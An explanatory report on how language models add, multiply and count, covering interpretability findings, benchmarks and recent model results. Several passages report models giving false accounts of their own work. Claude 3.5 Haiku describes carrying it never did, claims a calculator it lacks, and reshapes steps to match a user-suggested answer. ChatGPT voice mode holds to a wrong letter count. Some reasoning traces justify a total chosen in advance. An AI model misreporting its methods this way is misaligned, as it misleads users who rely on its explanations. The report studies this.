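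Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that language models represent numbers with periodic functions, which repeat at regular intervals and so are well suited to last digits. If the ten digits lie evenly around a circle, adding 9 to 6 means starting at 6 and moving nine places forward, past 0, to 5. A network can find the new position by multiplying and adding, using the formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

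Bai and colleagues found periodic representations in their multiplication network too, with even digits clearly separated from odd ones. Pretrained models' mistakes may reflect something similar. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that in products of one- and two-digit numbers, 94 percent of the wrong tens digits had the correct parity, compared with about 45 percent expected by chance. In products of two three-digit numbers, the figure for the hundreds digit was 91 percent, although only 26.5 percent of the answers were correct. The pattern did not appear in Gemma.

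### The model's false account of its method

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The reply describes the method taught in school, which is not how the network produced the answer.

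The proposed explanation is that a model learns to calculate and to explain calculations in different ways. Training adjusts its weights until its sums are correct, whatever method that produces, while its explanations imitate those that people wrote in the training data. The model therefore writes that it carried the one, because that is how people do addition.

The example comes from one small model, and Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a fraction of the mechanism, so they can't rule out a carrying step that it missed. But the example shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it got the answer. A model's explanation of how it reached a total is therefore not a reason to trust the total.

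A model can use reasoning written before the answer to calculate, because it reads those steps in later passes. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same model sometimes did this and sometimes did not. It worked out the square root of 64 when a problem required the square root of 0.64. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator it did not have and apparently guessed.

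In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had already got 4 as the final answer. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. In the square root problem, the model gave the correct value whatever the user suggested. Written steps can therefore be the real calculation or a justification for an answer chosen in advance, and the text alone may not show which. In arithmetic, at least, anyone can check each step independently.

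### Long sums and products in 2026 models

Deployed models can now handle much longer numbers, mostly because they can reason in writing before they answer. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested mainly 2025 models on 100 random sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits, and prompted them to give only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code. It still made some mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

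Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number a few places before adding. Bie and colleagues link these shifts to tokenization, since some models read several digits as one token. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Together, the two kinds account for 92.4 percent of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5. One would expect close carry errors from a model that estimates whether a carry is coming, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do, but nobody has traced the circuits behind these mistakes.

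Close carry errors occurred roughly independently. If the chance of an error is *p* at each column that totals 9 or 10, a sum with *k* such columns is free of these errors with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 of these columns, so an error rate of 1 percent per column would make about one sum in six wrong. Random sums also contain few long carry chains. A carry passes through three more columns only if the digits in each total exactly 9, which happens once in a thousand cases. The results are therefore weak evidence about sums with long chains, such as 99,999,999 + 1.

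Models have quickly improved at multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measured the difficulty of a problem as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits, and found that accuracy was often close to zero when this score exceeded 100. Multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros scores 100. In April 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported that frontier models stayed above 50 percent accuracy up to eight digits, and that every model failed at 15.

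In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had answered all 35 questions correctly by June, including a product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that product in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong then because of a rounding error, so the comparison overstates the progress. sanand0 also doesn't specify whether the models could use tools.

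The most recent comparison is from 31 October 2026. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 100 sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The strongest models could reason at length before answering:

| Model | Sums correct (of 100) | Products correct (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 120 |
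| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79 | 120 |

All the errors by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Gemini usually ran out of its token budget. The other two models gave complete answers well within the budget. These looked like their correct answers but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. Mohsenvand does not state outright that the models had no tools, but a model using a calculator would be unlikely to make mistakes like these.

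The best models can multiply 20-digit numbers, although multiplication belongs to a harder circuit class than adding two numbers. The limits on a single pass do not apply to a model that writes out its work. Its accuracy then depends on whether it can keep hundreds of digits in order without a mistake. A model with a perfect score on 120 products could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.5 percent.

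Mohsenvand's own system gives a stronger guarantee. A conventional program lays the numbers out in columns and shows a model with only 0.8 billion parameters three cells at a time, and the model supplies the next digit and carry. There are only 242 possible three-cell views for addition, and 2,446 for all the operations together. Mohsenvand checked every one and proved in Lean that a model that is right on all of them is right on numbers of any length, provided the program around it is correct. The system solved all 220 problems, while the model had solved only 23 before the extra training.

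The guarantee depends on the model reading only the current three cells at each step. Mohsenvand also proved that when each step can read earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning, passing a finite set of tests cannot guarantee correct results on longer inputs.

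## Counting letters in a word

In the best-known counting error, even the largest language models used to say that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, note that people usually blame tokenization, which cuts text into tokens. Experiments on letter counting support that explanation but suggest it is incomplete.

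### From letters to tokens

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives "berry" as a single unit, with no indication that it has five letters or that two of them are r's. To count the r's in a single pass, the model must have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and it must then add 1 + 0 + 2.

A model has to learn the letters of each token separately. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, put GPT-4o's vocabulary at about 200,000 tokens, which gives 5.2 million token-letter pairs. The same word can also take many forms. Rabe and colleagues list versions of "strawberry" with capital letters, a leading space or attached punctuation, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. The word "apple" appears in the vocabulary 11 times, and the model has to learn its spelling for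 each one.

Developers accept this because tokens save computation. "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes six tokens in GPT-4o but would take 25 if every letter were a token, and the whole network has to run once for each. Frequent sequences of letters get their own tokens, so "girlfriend" is two tokens and "measurement" is one. A model therefore can't count the e's in "measurement" by adding up counts from smaller tokens, and must have learned that this single token contains three.

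### Why the limits on long inputs do not apply

The theorems about long inputs do not explain why models miscount the r's in "strawberry", because the word is only three tokens long and has only three r's. Rounding and representational collapse cause trouble only in much longer inputs. Crowded embeddings are also an unlikely cause, since there are only 26 letters and large models have thousands of dimensions.

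If every letter were a token, even tiny transformers could learn to count letters. The one-layer networks of Behrens and colleagues counted almost perfectly in sequences of ten symbols, the length of "strawberry". This suggests that language models lack information about spelling. If so, they should count letters better when extra training or their embeddings provide that information.

### Errors on 7,790 words

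Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, how many r's there were in each of 7,790 words. They picked the words at random from an English word list, with short and long words equally represented. GPT-4o was wrong about 1,188 of them, or 15.25 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a small set of other words labeled with their number of r's. The fine-tuned model made only 57 errors on the same test, or 0.74 percent.

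They did the same for the letters a and m, and tested every version on all three letters:

| Model | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues think that fine-tuning taught the model how many r's each token contains, so that it could add them up in new words. This fits the drop in errors on r, but it can't explain why the same model also improved on m, since the number of r's in a token doesn't help with counting its m's. The model must already have had some information about the m's, and training on r's probably taught it to use that information. So the model originally failed partly because it didn't use what it had learned about spelling. Researchers have also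 found letter counts in a model's early layers that its later layers suppress.

The letter a is an exception. Training on r or m left the error rate on a at about 13 percent, while training on a reduced the errors on both r and m. The paper gives no reason for this.

The error rates also make the task look easier than it is, because they include words that do not contain the letter. A program that always answered 0 would get all of those right, and most words on the list probably contain no m.

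### Embeddings that carry spelling

Rabe and colleagues built spelling into the model's token embeddings. Each embedding is the average of the usual learned vector and a second vector that depends on the token's letters. To make the second vector, they give each possible byte its own learned vector, rotate it according to the byte's place in the token, and add up the rotated vectors for the token's first 16 bytes. In plain English text, each letter is one byte.

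Without the rotation, the sum would be a histogram of the token's letters, much like the one uniform attention computes over a list. The largest of these models has 1,536 dimensions for 256 possible bytes, enough to give each byte a separate direction.

The researchers trained models with and without the new embeddings on the same text in the same order. They then tested the largest pair, with roughly 800 million parameters each, on words of 4 to 10 letters, with three worked examples in every prompt:

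| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Embeddings with spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% correct | 27.4% correct |
| Name the letter at a given place | 10.3% correct | 16.2% correct |
| Write a word backwards | 0% correct | 0% correct |

The better model still got nearly three quarters of the 2,450 counting questions wrong. In words this short, the answer is almost always 0, 1, 2 or 3, so always giving the most common of these would be right at least about a quarter of the time. The model with ordinary embeddings scored below that minimum, and the better model scored barely above it. Giving a small model the letters in each token evidently does not teach it to add them up across tokens.

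It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from the spelling itself. The new embeddings made the models slightly better at predicting text in general. When the researchers gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random, about three quarters of that improvement remained. This check did not cover letter counting, where correct spelling should matter more.

The same two models also answered the strawberry question. The one with ordinary embeddings answered 2 and the one with spelling answered 3. Someone who had tried only this word might have concluded that the new embeddings had solved the problem.

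### Variations on the strawberry question

By November 2025, leading models answered the plain strawberry question correctly. Rabe and colleagues tried slight variations and on 16 November recorded mistakes by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r and adding a parenthesis was enough to make Gemini fail. Other mistakes involved misspelled words and a made-up word.

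We would expect these mistakes from a model that has memorized the answer to the famous question. Such a model is right about "strawberry" but also answers 3 for "strawberrry", which has four r's. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues collected further examples, which they present as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. They picked the November examples from a few attempts to make the models fail, so the examples show that mistakes were easy to find, but not how common they were.

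Tokenization is a less convincing explanation for an error from September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a user asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". ChatGPT answers three, although there are four. It then spells the word out letter by letter and still answers three. The user objects several times, but ChatGPT doesn't change its answer.

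ChatGPT also told the user it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a more powerful model but had not done so.

Spelling out a word normally makes its letters easier to count. In this case the model had already given an answer, and its later replies matched that answer instead of the letters. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it changed the steps of a calculation to fit a result the user had suggested. Still, this is one video of one speech system, and a speech model may not process spelled-out letters the way a text model does.

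### Humanity's First Exam

The strawberry examples suggest that one right answer is poor evidence of a reliable method, but they do not show how often a right answer misleads. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a wide range of easy questions. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. The model cannot search the web or run code.

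The top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8 percent of the families. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 percent on a single try and passed 92.4 percent of the families. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent and the weakest model 18.6 percent. All of the top five scored 100 percent on a more lenient measure that allows for failed attempts, so their failures did not come from a lack of ability.

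If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a small share of the families. For the best models, one right answer to an easy question is therefore fairly good evidence that they can also handle close variants, except on a few kinds of question that they answer correctly only some of the time.

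This clustering also matters for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if the errors add up. With independent errors and 97 percent accuracy per step, a model would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. When errors cluster, it should do better than that on tasks made up of steps it handles well, and much worse on tasks that repeat one of its weak points.

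The scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters also missed some questions, averaging 90.8 percent on a single attempt, which is lower than the top models' scores.

Most of the mistakes also had little to do with counting symbols in text. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception. According to Rojas, 31 percent of all wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image, and 23 percent from miscounting objects. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is only 4, so the hard part is probably seeing which mugs qualify, and a mistake is little evidence of whether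 a model can count letters.

The other 27 percent of wrong answers include all the mistakes on text-only prompts. Rojas reports 228 of these prompts and 316 that include an image. Even if that whole 27 percent came from text-only prompts, models would have failed on them only about half as often as on prompts with images. Extra reasoning before the answer also helped far more with text and symbols than with images.

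## How far deployed models can count

Counting the letters in a word or the mugs in a picture involves only small totals. Two groups of researchers have measured how far deployed models can count without tools. One group used lists of identical symbols, so the model only had to count. The other used long documents, where the model first had to decide which entries to count.

### A ladder of longer and longer lists

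*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) gave 126 language model variants lists such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items as a single integer. It called the longest range a model could handle its Stable Counting Capacity.

Each level of the test had a central length *L*, starting at 32. The model got 16 lists whose lengths varied at random by up to 20 percent around *L*, so between 51 and 77 items when *L* was 64. It passed the level if

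(|answer₁ − count₁| + … + |answer₁₆ − count₁₆|) / (16 · *L*) < 0.05

After a pass, the test used longer lists. After a failure, it searched between the highest level passed and the lowest level failed. The random lengths prevent a model from passing by always giving the same number, because answering 64 every time at the level for 64 gives an average error of about 10 percent.

The 5 percent limit doesn't require exact counting, however. At that level, a model that was off by three on every list would pass without a single right answer. But one wild guess, such as 500 for a list of 64, makes the model fail the whole level, even if the other 15 answers are exact. The measure therefore shows roughly where a model loses count, but not whether it was counting exactly before that.

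Dai and Fan later fixed this in their revised study of 205 models. They gave each model one list of every length, starting from 1, and scored its answers as exactly right or wrong. They now define capacity as the length up to which a model is right more often than not, so a single mistake does not determine it. This matters because nearly every model was right again at some length above its first mistake.

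### Capacities of named models

The table gives the exact capacities of some models that can run with reasoning off or on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
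| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Among models measured only once, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 518, Grok 4.6 reached 226, GPT-5 reached 101 and GPT-4o reached 50. Small differences mean little, because two runs of the test on the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent. The catalogue predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Newer models often count further, as the first version of the paper noted, but the trend is too uneven to show that the limit will disappear by itself. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. But the record of 627 belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, and several leading product lines have since gotten worse. With reasoning on, Claude Opus fell from 622 in version 4.6 to 109 in version 4.8. OpenAI's models rose from 101 for GPT-5 to about 200 for GPT-5.4, then fell below 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can get better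 at hard problems while getting worse at counting: over the same releases in which its counting declined, Claude Opus improved on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. Dai and Fan do not explain the decline.

A model's capacity and its particular mistakes are consistent enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested a reseller that listed several Claude models. Every listed model they scanned had a capacity of 460 to 480 and made the same mistakes at the same lengths, although the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that it was using a single model for all the listings.

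### What happens past the limit

Claude-fable-5's counting accuracy fell abruptly over about 30 items. It was above 80 percent up to about 313 items and below 20 percent from 345 onward.

In the first version of the test, wrong answers clustered at round numbers, most often 500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the true count closely and then jumped to answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. About 5 percent of all replies did not contain a valid single number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or contained stray code formatting. Dai and Fan concluded that exact execution "collapses into guessing".

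The revised test shows that some models keep part of the count. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, on lists of up to 479 items. Guessing would get about one in ten right. The model made the same error of 100 when it wrote the number in words, so the error does not come from writing the digits of the final answer. It could still come from the reasoning, where the model might skip from one hundred to the next.

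### Changing the symbol

How high a model counts can depend on the symbols used, whereas someone who counts by adding one for each item should do equally well with any symbol. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 *a*'s separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 370 to 42 with the same change, while Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at about 350. Llama 4 Maverick counted 55 copies of "a" but only 5 copies of "aa".

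The number of tokens does not explain these differences. For one of the models that did badly with section signs, the new separator added only a tenth of a token per item. A symbol can work well for one model and badly for another, but models that count far with one symbol usually count far with the others. Across 16 models and 11 kinds of list, the model accounted for about 77 percent of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the kind of list for about 6 percent.

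Some models also count identical items more accurately than mixed ones. In six open-weight models that answered immediately, accuracy fell to between 10 and 48 percent when the counted item was mixed with others, even though the counts were well within each model's capacity. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before answering, did nearly as well on mixed lists. It counted up to 326 copies of a digit scattered among other digits, compared with 352 identical items.

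### Adding a second task

Dai and Fan first tested how a second task affects counting in GPT-5.4 mini. The model had to count between 32 and 96 markers while answering a question from a standard benchmark. Questions about reasoning and code increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did. Counting a second symbol interfered less. They concluded that problem solving and counting compete for the same limited resource inside the model.

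That conclusion was too strong, because GPT-5.4 mini has an exact capacity of only 57 and many of these lists were already too long for it. The revised paper tested the idea again with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, running each condition five times. In single runs, applying a rule to a row of digits had seemed to cut capacity by about a third in both models, but the effect disappeared in the repeats. One effect remained in each model. Following a chain of links between words cut Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third, and applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini's by about a fifth. The drop in Gemini's capacity was too small to distinguish reliably from the effect of a grid that required no work.

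### Why reasoning barely helps

The test demands a bare integer, which leaves models no room to work when reasoning is off. But Dai and Fan also compared 77 models with reasoning off and on, and the median change in capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens. Results varied widely. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models, including several DeepSeek models that had started at 10 to 15 items, and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had run out of tokens, but giving them four times as many raised the median gain across all 77 by only one item.

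The researchers examined 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the written reasoning did not lead to the number the model gave. Some models named a total first and then wrote checks that agreed with it. Others copied out the list, numbering each item, and reported the last number in their copy, which was often round. One counted to 1,000 before noting that it still had to count the list. The written reasoning could also fail to lead to a right answer. One model stopped tallying at 93 and then gave the correct answer, 198. However, some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so these texts may leave out some of the work.

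Dai and Fan argue that a model loses its place in the list because all the items look the same. If it writes "57" in its reasoning, nothing in the list shows which *a* was the 57th. Written steps help more when each step refers to something distinct.

A copying test partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy a list of up to 448 items exactly, five times as many as it could count. Evidently it can keep its place in a long list while writing, at least when it does not also have to keep count. On longer lists it duplicated items, and Gemini 3.7 Flash began to drop blocks of 50 to 200 items when lists reached about 420 items. An agent that copies a long repetitive list into a program can therefore give the program the wrong list.

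The researchers found no prompt that raised the models' counting capacity, but they tried very few. They did not ask the models to number every item in a visible answer, as a careful person might when counting.

### Inside Gemma 3

Dai and Fan looked for the count inside Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items and soon began repeating answers such as 60 and 100. A simple linear readout of the model's internal state followed the true count closely, but stopped doing so at the same length at which the answers went wrong.

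The researchers then replaced parts of the model's internal state while it counted a list of 10 items, using states from lists of 1 to 26 items. Replacing the states at all the item positions strongly changed the answer in the middle layers, around layer 31 of 62. Replacing only the state at the last position before the answer changed the answer only in late layers, from about layer 51. The model seems to build up the count across the list in its middle layers and move it to the final position later. But when the researchers used lists too long for the model to count correctly and shifted the count readable from its internal state to the correct value, the model did not reliably recover the right answer.

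In the revised paper, Dai and Fan tested six other open models and found that some information about the count remains past the limit. Beyond each model's capacity, the readout from an early layer still rose with list length, though more slowly, while the readout from the last layer fell. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that a usable count can also fail to reach the answer on much shorter lists, of at most 15 words.

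### Do models fail to follow the rule?

The first version of the paper drew the broad conclusion that language models count by using up a finite set of internal states, like someone counting on their fingers, rather than by applying a rule. The abrupt failures and the effect of changing the symbol both fit this explanation. That version also expressed doubt that models can reliably follow rules in general.

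A limited counting range is weak evidence that a model lacks a correct method, because a system can apply a correct method and still exceed its capacity. An eight-digit calculator adds correctly until the result no longer fits. Limited precision would likewise make even a transformer with a sound method fail at some length.

Dai and Fan's own later experiments are stronger evidence against the broad claim. They gave three models tasks that also require applying a simple rule many times, but in which every step is different:

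- In one task, the model followed a chain in which each word points to another. Claude Sonnet 5 followed about 300 links, although it could count only 89 items.
- In another, it applied a list of additions and subtractions to a starting number. Claude Sonnet 5 was still reliable at 320 steps, the longest list in the test.
- In a third, it tracked the state of a small machine as it read a series of words. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, got 97 percent of these right on series of up to 320 words.

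These models can follow a rule for hundreds of steps. The revised paper replaces the claim about rules with a narrower suggestion, that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to keep a running summary that changes at every step and isn't recorded in any single part of the text. Dai and Fan present this as a hypothesis and say they have not shown that a model needs to count well to do long tasks.

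The main evidence that counting matters more widely is a correlation. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail at it. Across 24 models, those that counted further could also complete longer tasks. This relationship held after controlling for general capability and correcting for the 66 benchmarks screened to find it. It did not hold within one product line. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the length of task the model could complete rose from 100 to 719 minutes while its counting capacity stayed near 600, so better counting cannot have caused that improvement.

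### Totals from a long document

The entries in a real log or a set of customer reviews differ, so a model has to classify each one before counting them. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, built from ten existing collections of short texts, including text messages, news headlines and film reviews. People had already sorted the texts in each collection into 2 to 10 categories, such as spam and not spam.

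The researchers combined these texts into documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens and gave each text a date and a user number. The model receives the texts but not their categories. A typical question is "how many data points should be classified as label 'spam'?" Others ask which category is most common, which user has the most entries in a category, or whether a category became more frequent after a certain date. Judging by the average length of the texts, a document of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,100 text messages or 320 film reviews.

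To keep the sorting easy, the researchers removed any text that two weaker models both put in the wrong category, which was never more than 0.635 percent of a collection. A numerical answer that is off by *k* gets a score of 0.75ᵏ, so being off by one earns 0.75 and being off by ten earns about 0.06. All other questions require the exact answer. The scores below are averages over all the questions, out of 100:

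| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 57 | 25 |
| o3 | 87 | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 |

These scores do not track how many identical symbols each model can count. Claude Sonnet 4 can count about 300 or more and GPT-5 only 101, yet GPT-5 scored clearly higher on the shorter documents and about the same at 128,000 tokens. This may be because the entries in these documents are distinct, so a model can label them one by one in its reasoning.

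That approach uses a lot of text, and many low scores come from models that never gave an answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit without answering on 64 percent of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro on 45 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing for the same reason. More reasoning also stopped helping as documents grew. GPT-5 nano did better at high effort than at low effort on short documents, but effort made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

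GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 mainly because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32 percent of the questions and got 53 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 45 percent right. A refusal earns no credit on the benchmark, but it is usually better than a wrong number for someone relying on the total.

### Sorting errors and counting errors

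A model can get a total wrong by putting entries in the wrong category or by adding them up incorrectly. To separate these errors, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the same documents with the correct category written next to each text. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model. The gains were not consistently larger on longer documents, where classification errors would have had more chance to accumulate. GPT-5 nano also gained no more than the much stronger GPT-5.

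Classification errors could easily have made the totals wrong. A model that misjudged 1 percent of 2,100 messages would put 21 in the wrong category, and even if some of those errors cancelled out, the total would probably be off by several. But correcting the categories helped little because the models were mostly failing at the rest of the task, which includes finding the entries for a particular user or period, adding them up, and finishing before running out of tokens. The experiment does not show how much each of these contributes to the failures.

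The second half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, so questions such as how many times the players rolled in an episode have reliable answers. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long. When the input increased from one episode to three, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 65 to 54 and GPT-5's fell from 59 to 37.

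Deciding what counts is harder here. Players mention many numbers that are not rolls, and they sometimes take back a roll and repeat it, which the records count as a single roll. Giving the models a list of spells or types of roll raised the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 by only 3 or 4 points. With the list, the models don't need to know the game, but they still have to interpret the conversation, so this test separates the two kinds of error less cleanly than the one with labelled texts.

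A more recent result comes from Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, who gave GPT-5.4 newly generated documents of the first kind:

| Document length (tokens) | GPT-5.4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 72 | 23 |
| 40,000 | 60 | 18 |
| 80,000 | 54 | 18 |
| 160,000 | 56 | 19 |
| 320,000 | 48 | 16 |

GPT-5.4 read each document in one piece, with medium reasoning. Each score is based on only 30 questions, so the margin of error is well over 10 points, and the small rise between 80,000 and 160,000 tokens could be due to chance. The scores are also too imprecise to show whether GPT-5.4 counts better than GPT-5. On documents longer than 40,000 tokens, a much smaller model that Sandlund trained to split documents into pieces did about as well as GPT-5.4.

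## When the right count is inside the model and the answer is wrong

Language models also count when nobody asks them to. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, so it must track how many characters the line already has, even though its input tokens don't include their lengths. Many models do this fairly well, yet they often miscount a list of a dozen words, even when a simple readout can recover the right number from their internal state.

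### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

Gurnee and colleagues give an example with lines of at most 50 characters. One line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The model needs the length of the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

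Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the length of the current line so far. They multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters, the average length of a token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads make this switch at different distances from the line break, so together they cover the whole line.

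When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, somewhat like a helix. A linear probe, which is a simple readout trained to recover a quantity from a layer's vectors, still predicts the count after the second layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That accuracy alone could suggest that the model stores the count as a single number that grows along a straight line.

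Placing the counts along a curve keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts reasonably far apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, and giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. The count is still only an estimate, since probes trained to pick one of the 150 values had a typical error of about five characters.

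### Comparing the count with the line width

Each line break carries information about the width of the line it ends. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare that width with the current count, using the count as the query and the width as the key. The head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count matches a width slightly larger than itself. A head with an offset of five would match a count of 45 with a width of 50, and a count of 75 with a width of 80. It therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

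This would not work if both numbers lay on a straight line, because their dot product would be proportional to the count times the width. That product keeps growing and has no peak where the two numbers match.

A single boundary head can produce nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses about three heads with different offsets. Their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not.

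Two interventions show that the model uses this representation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum example with the average vector for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only those six dimensions.

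Some character sequences mislead the model. Lists of code changes use "@@" to mark places where a new line count can sensibly start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to the "@@", and the model stopped predicting the break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tried did only moderate damage, and the few that did serious damage were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Logs contain many such symbols, so a model may track lengths less reliably in logs than in prose.

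### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the test with open models and 150-character lines. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9 percent of the line breaks and Qwen3-8B 62.5 percent, while no GPT-2 model exceeded 20 percent. The better models had a similar curve, mostly within three dimensions. The count was easiest to read a few layers later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech did not intervene on the curve, so its results do not show that the models use it.

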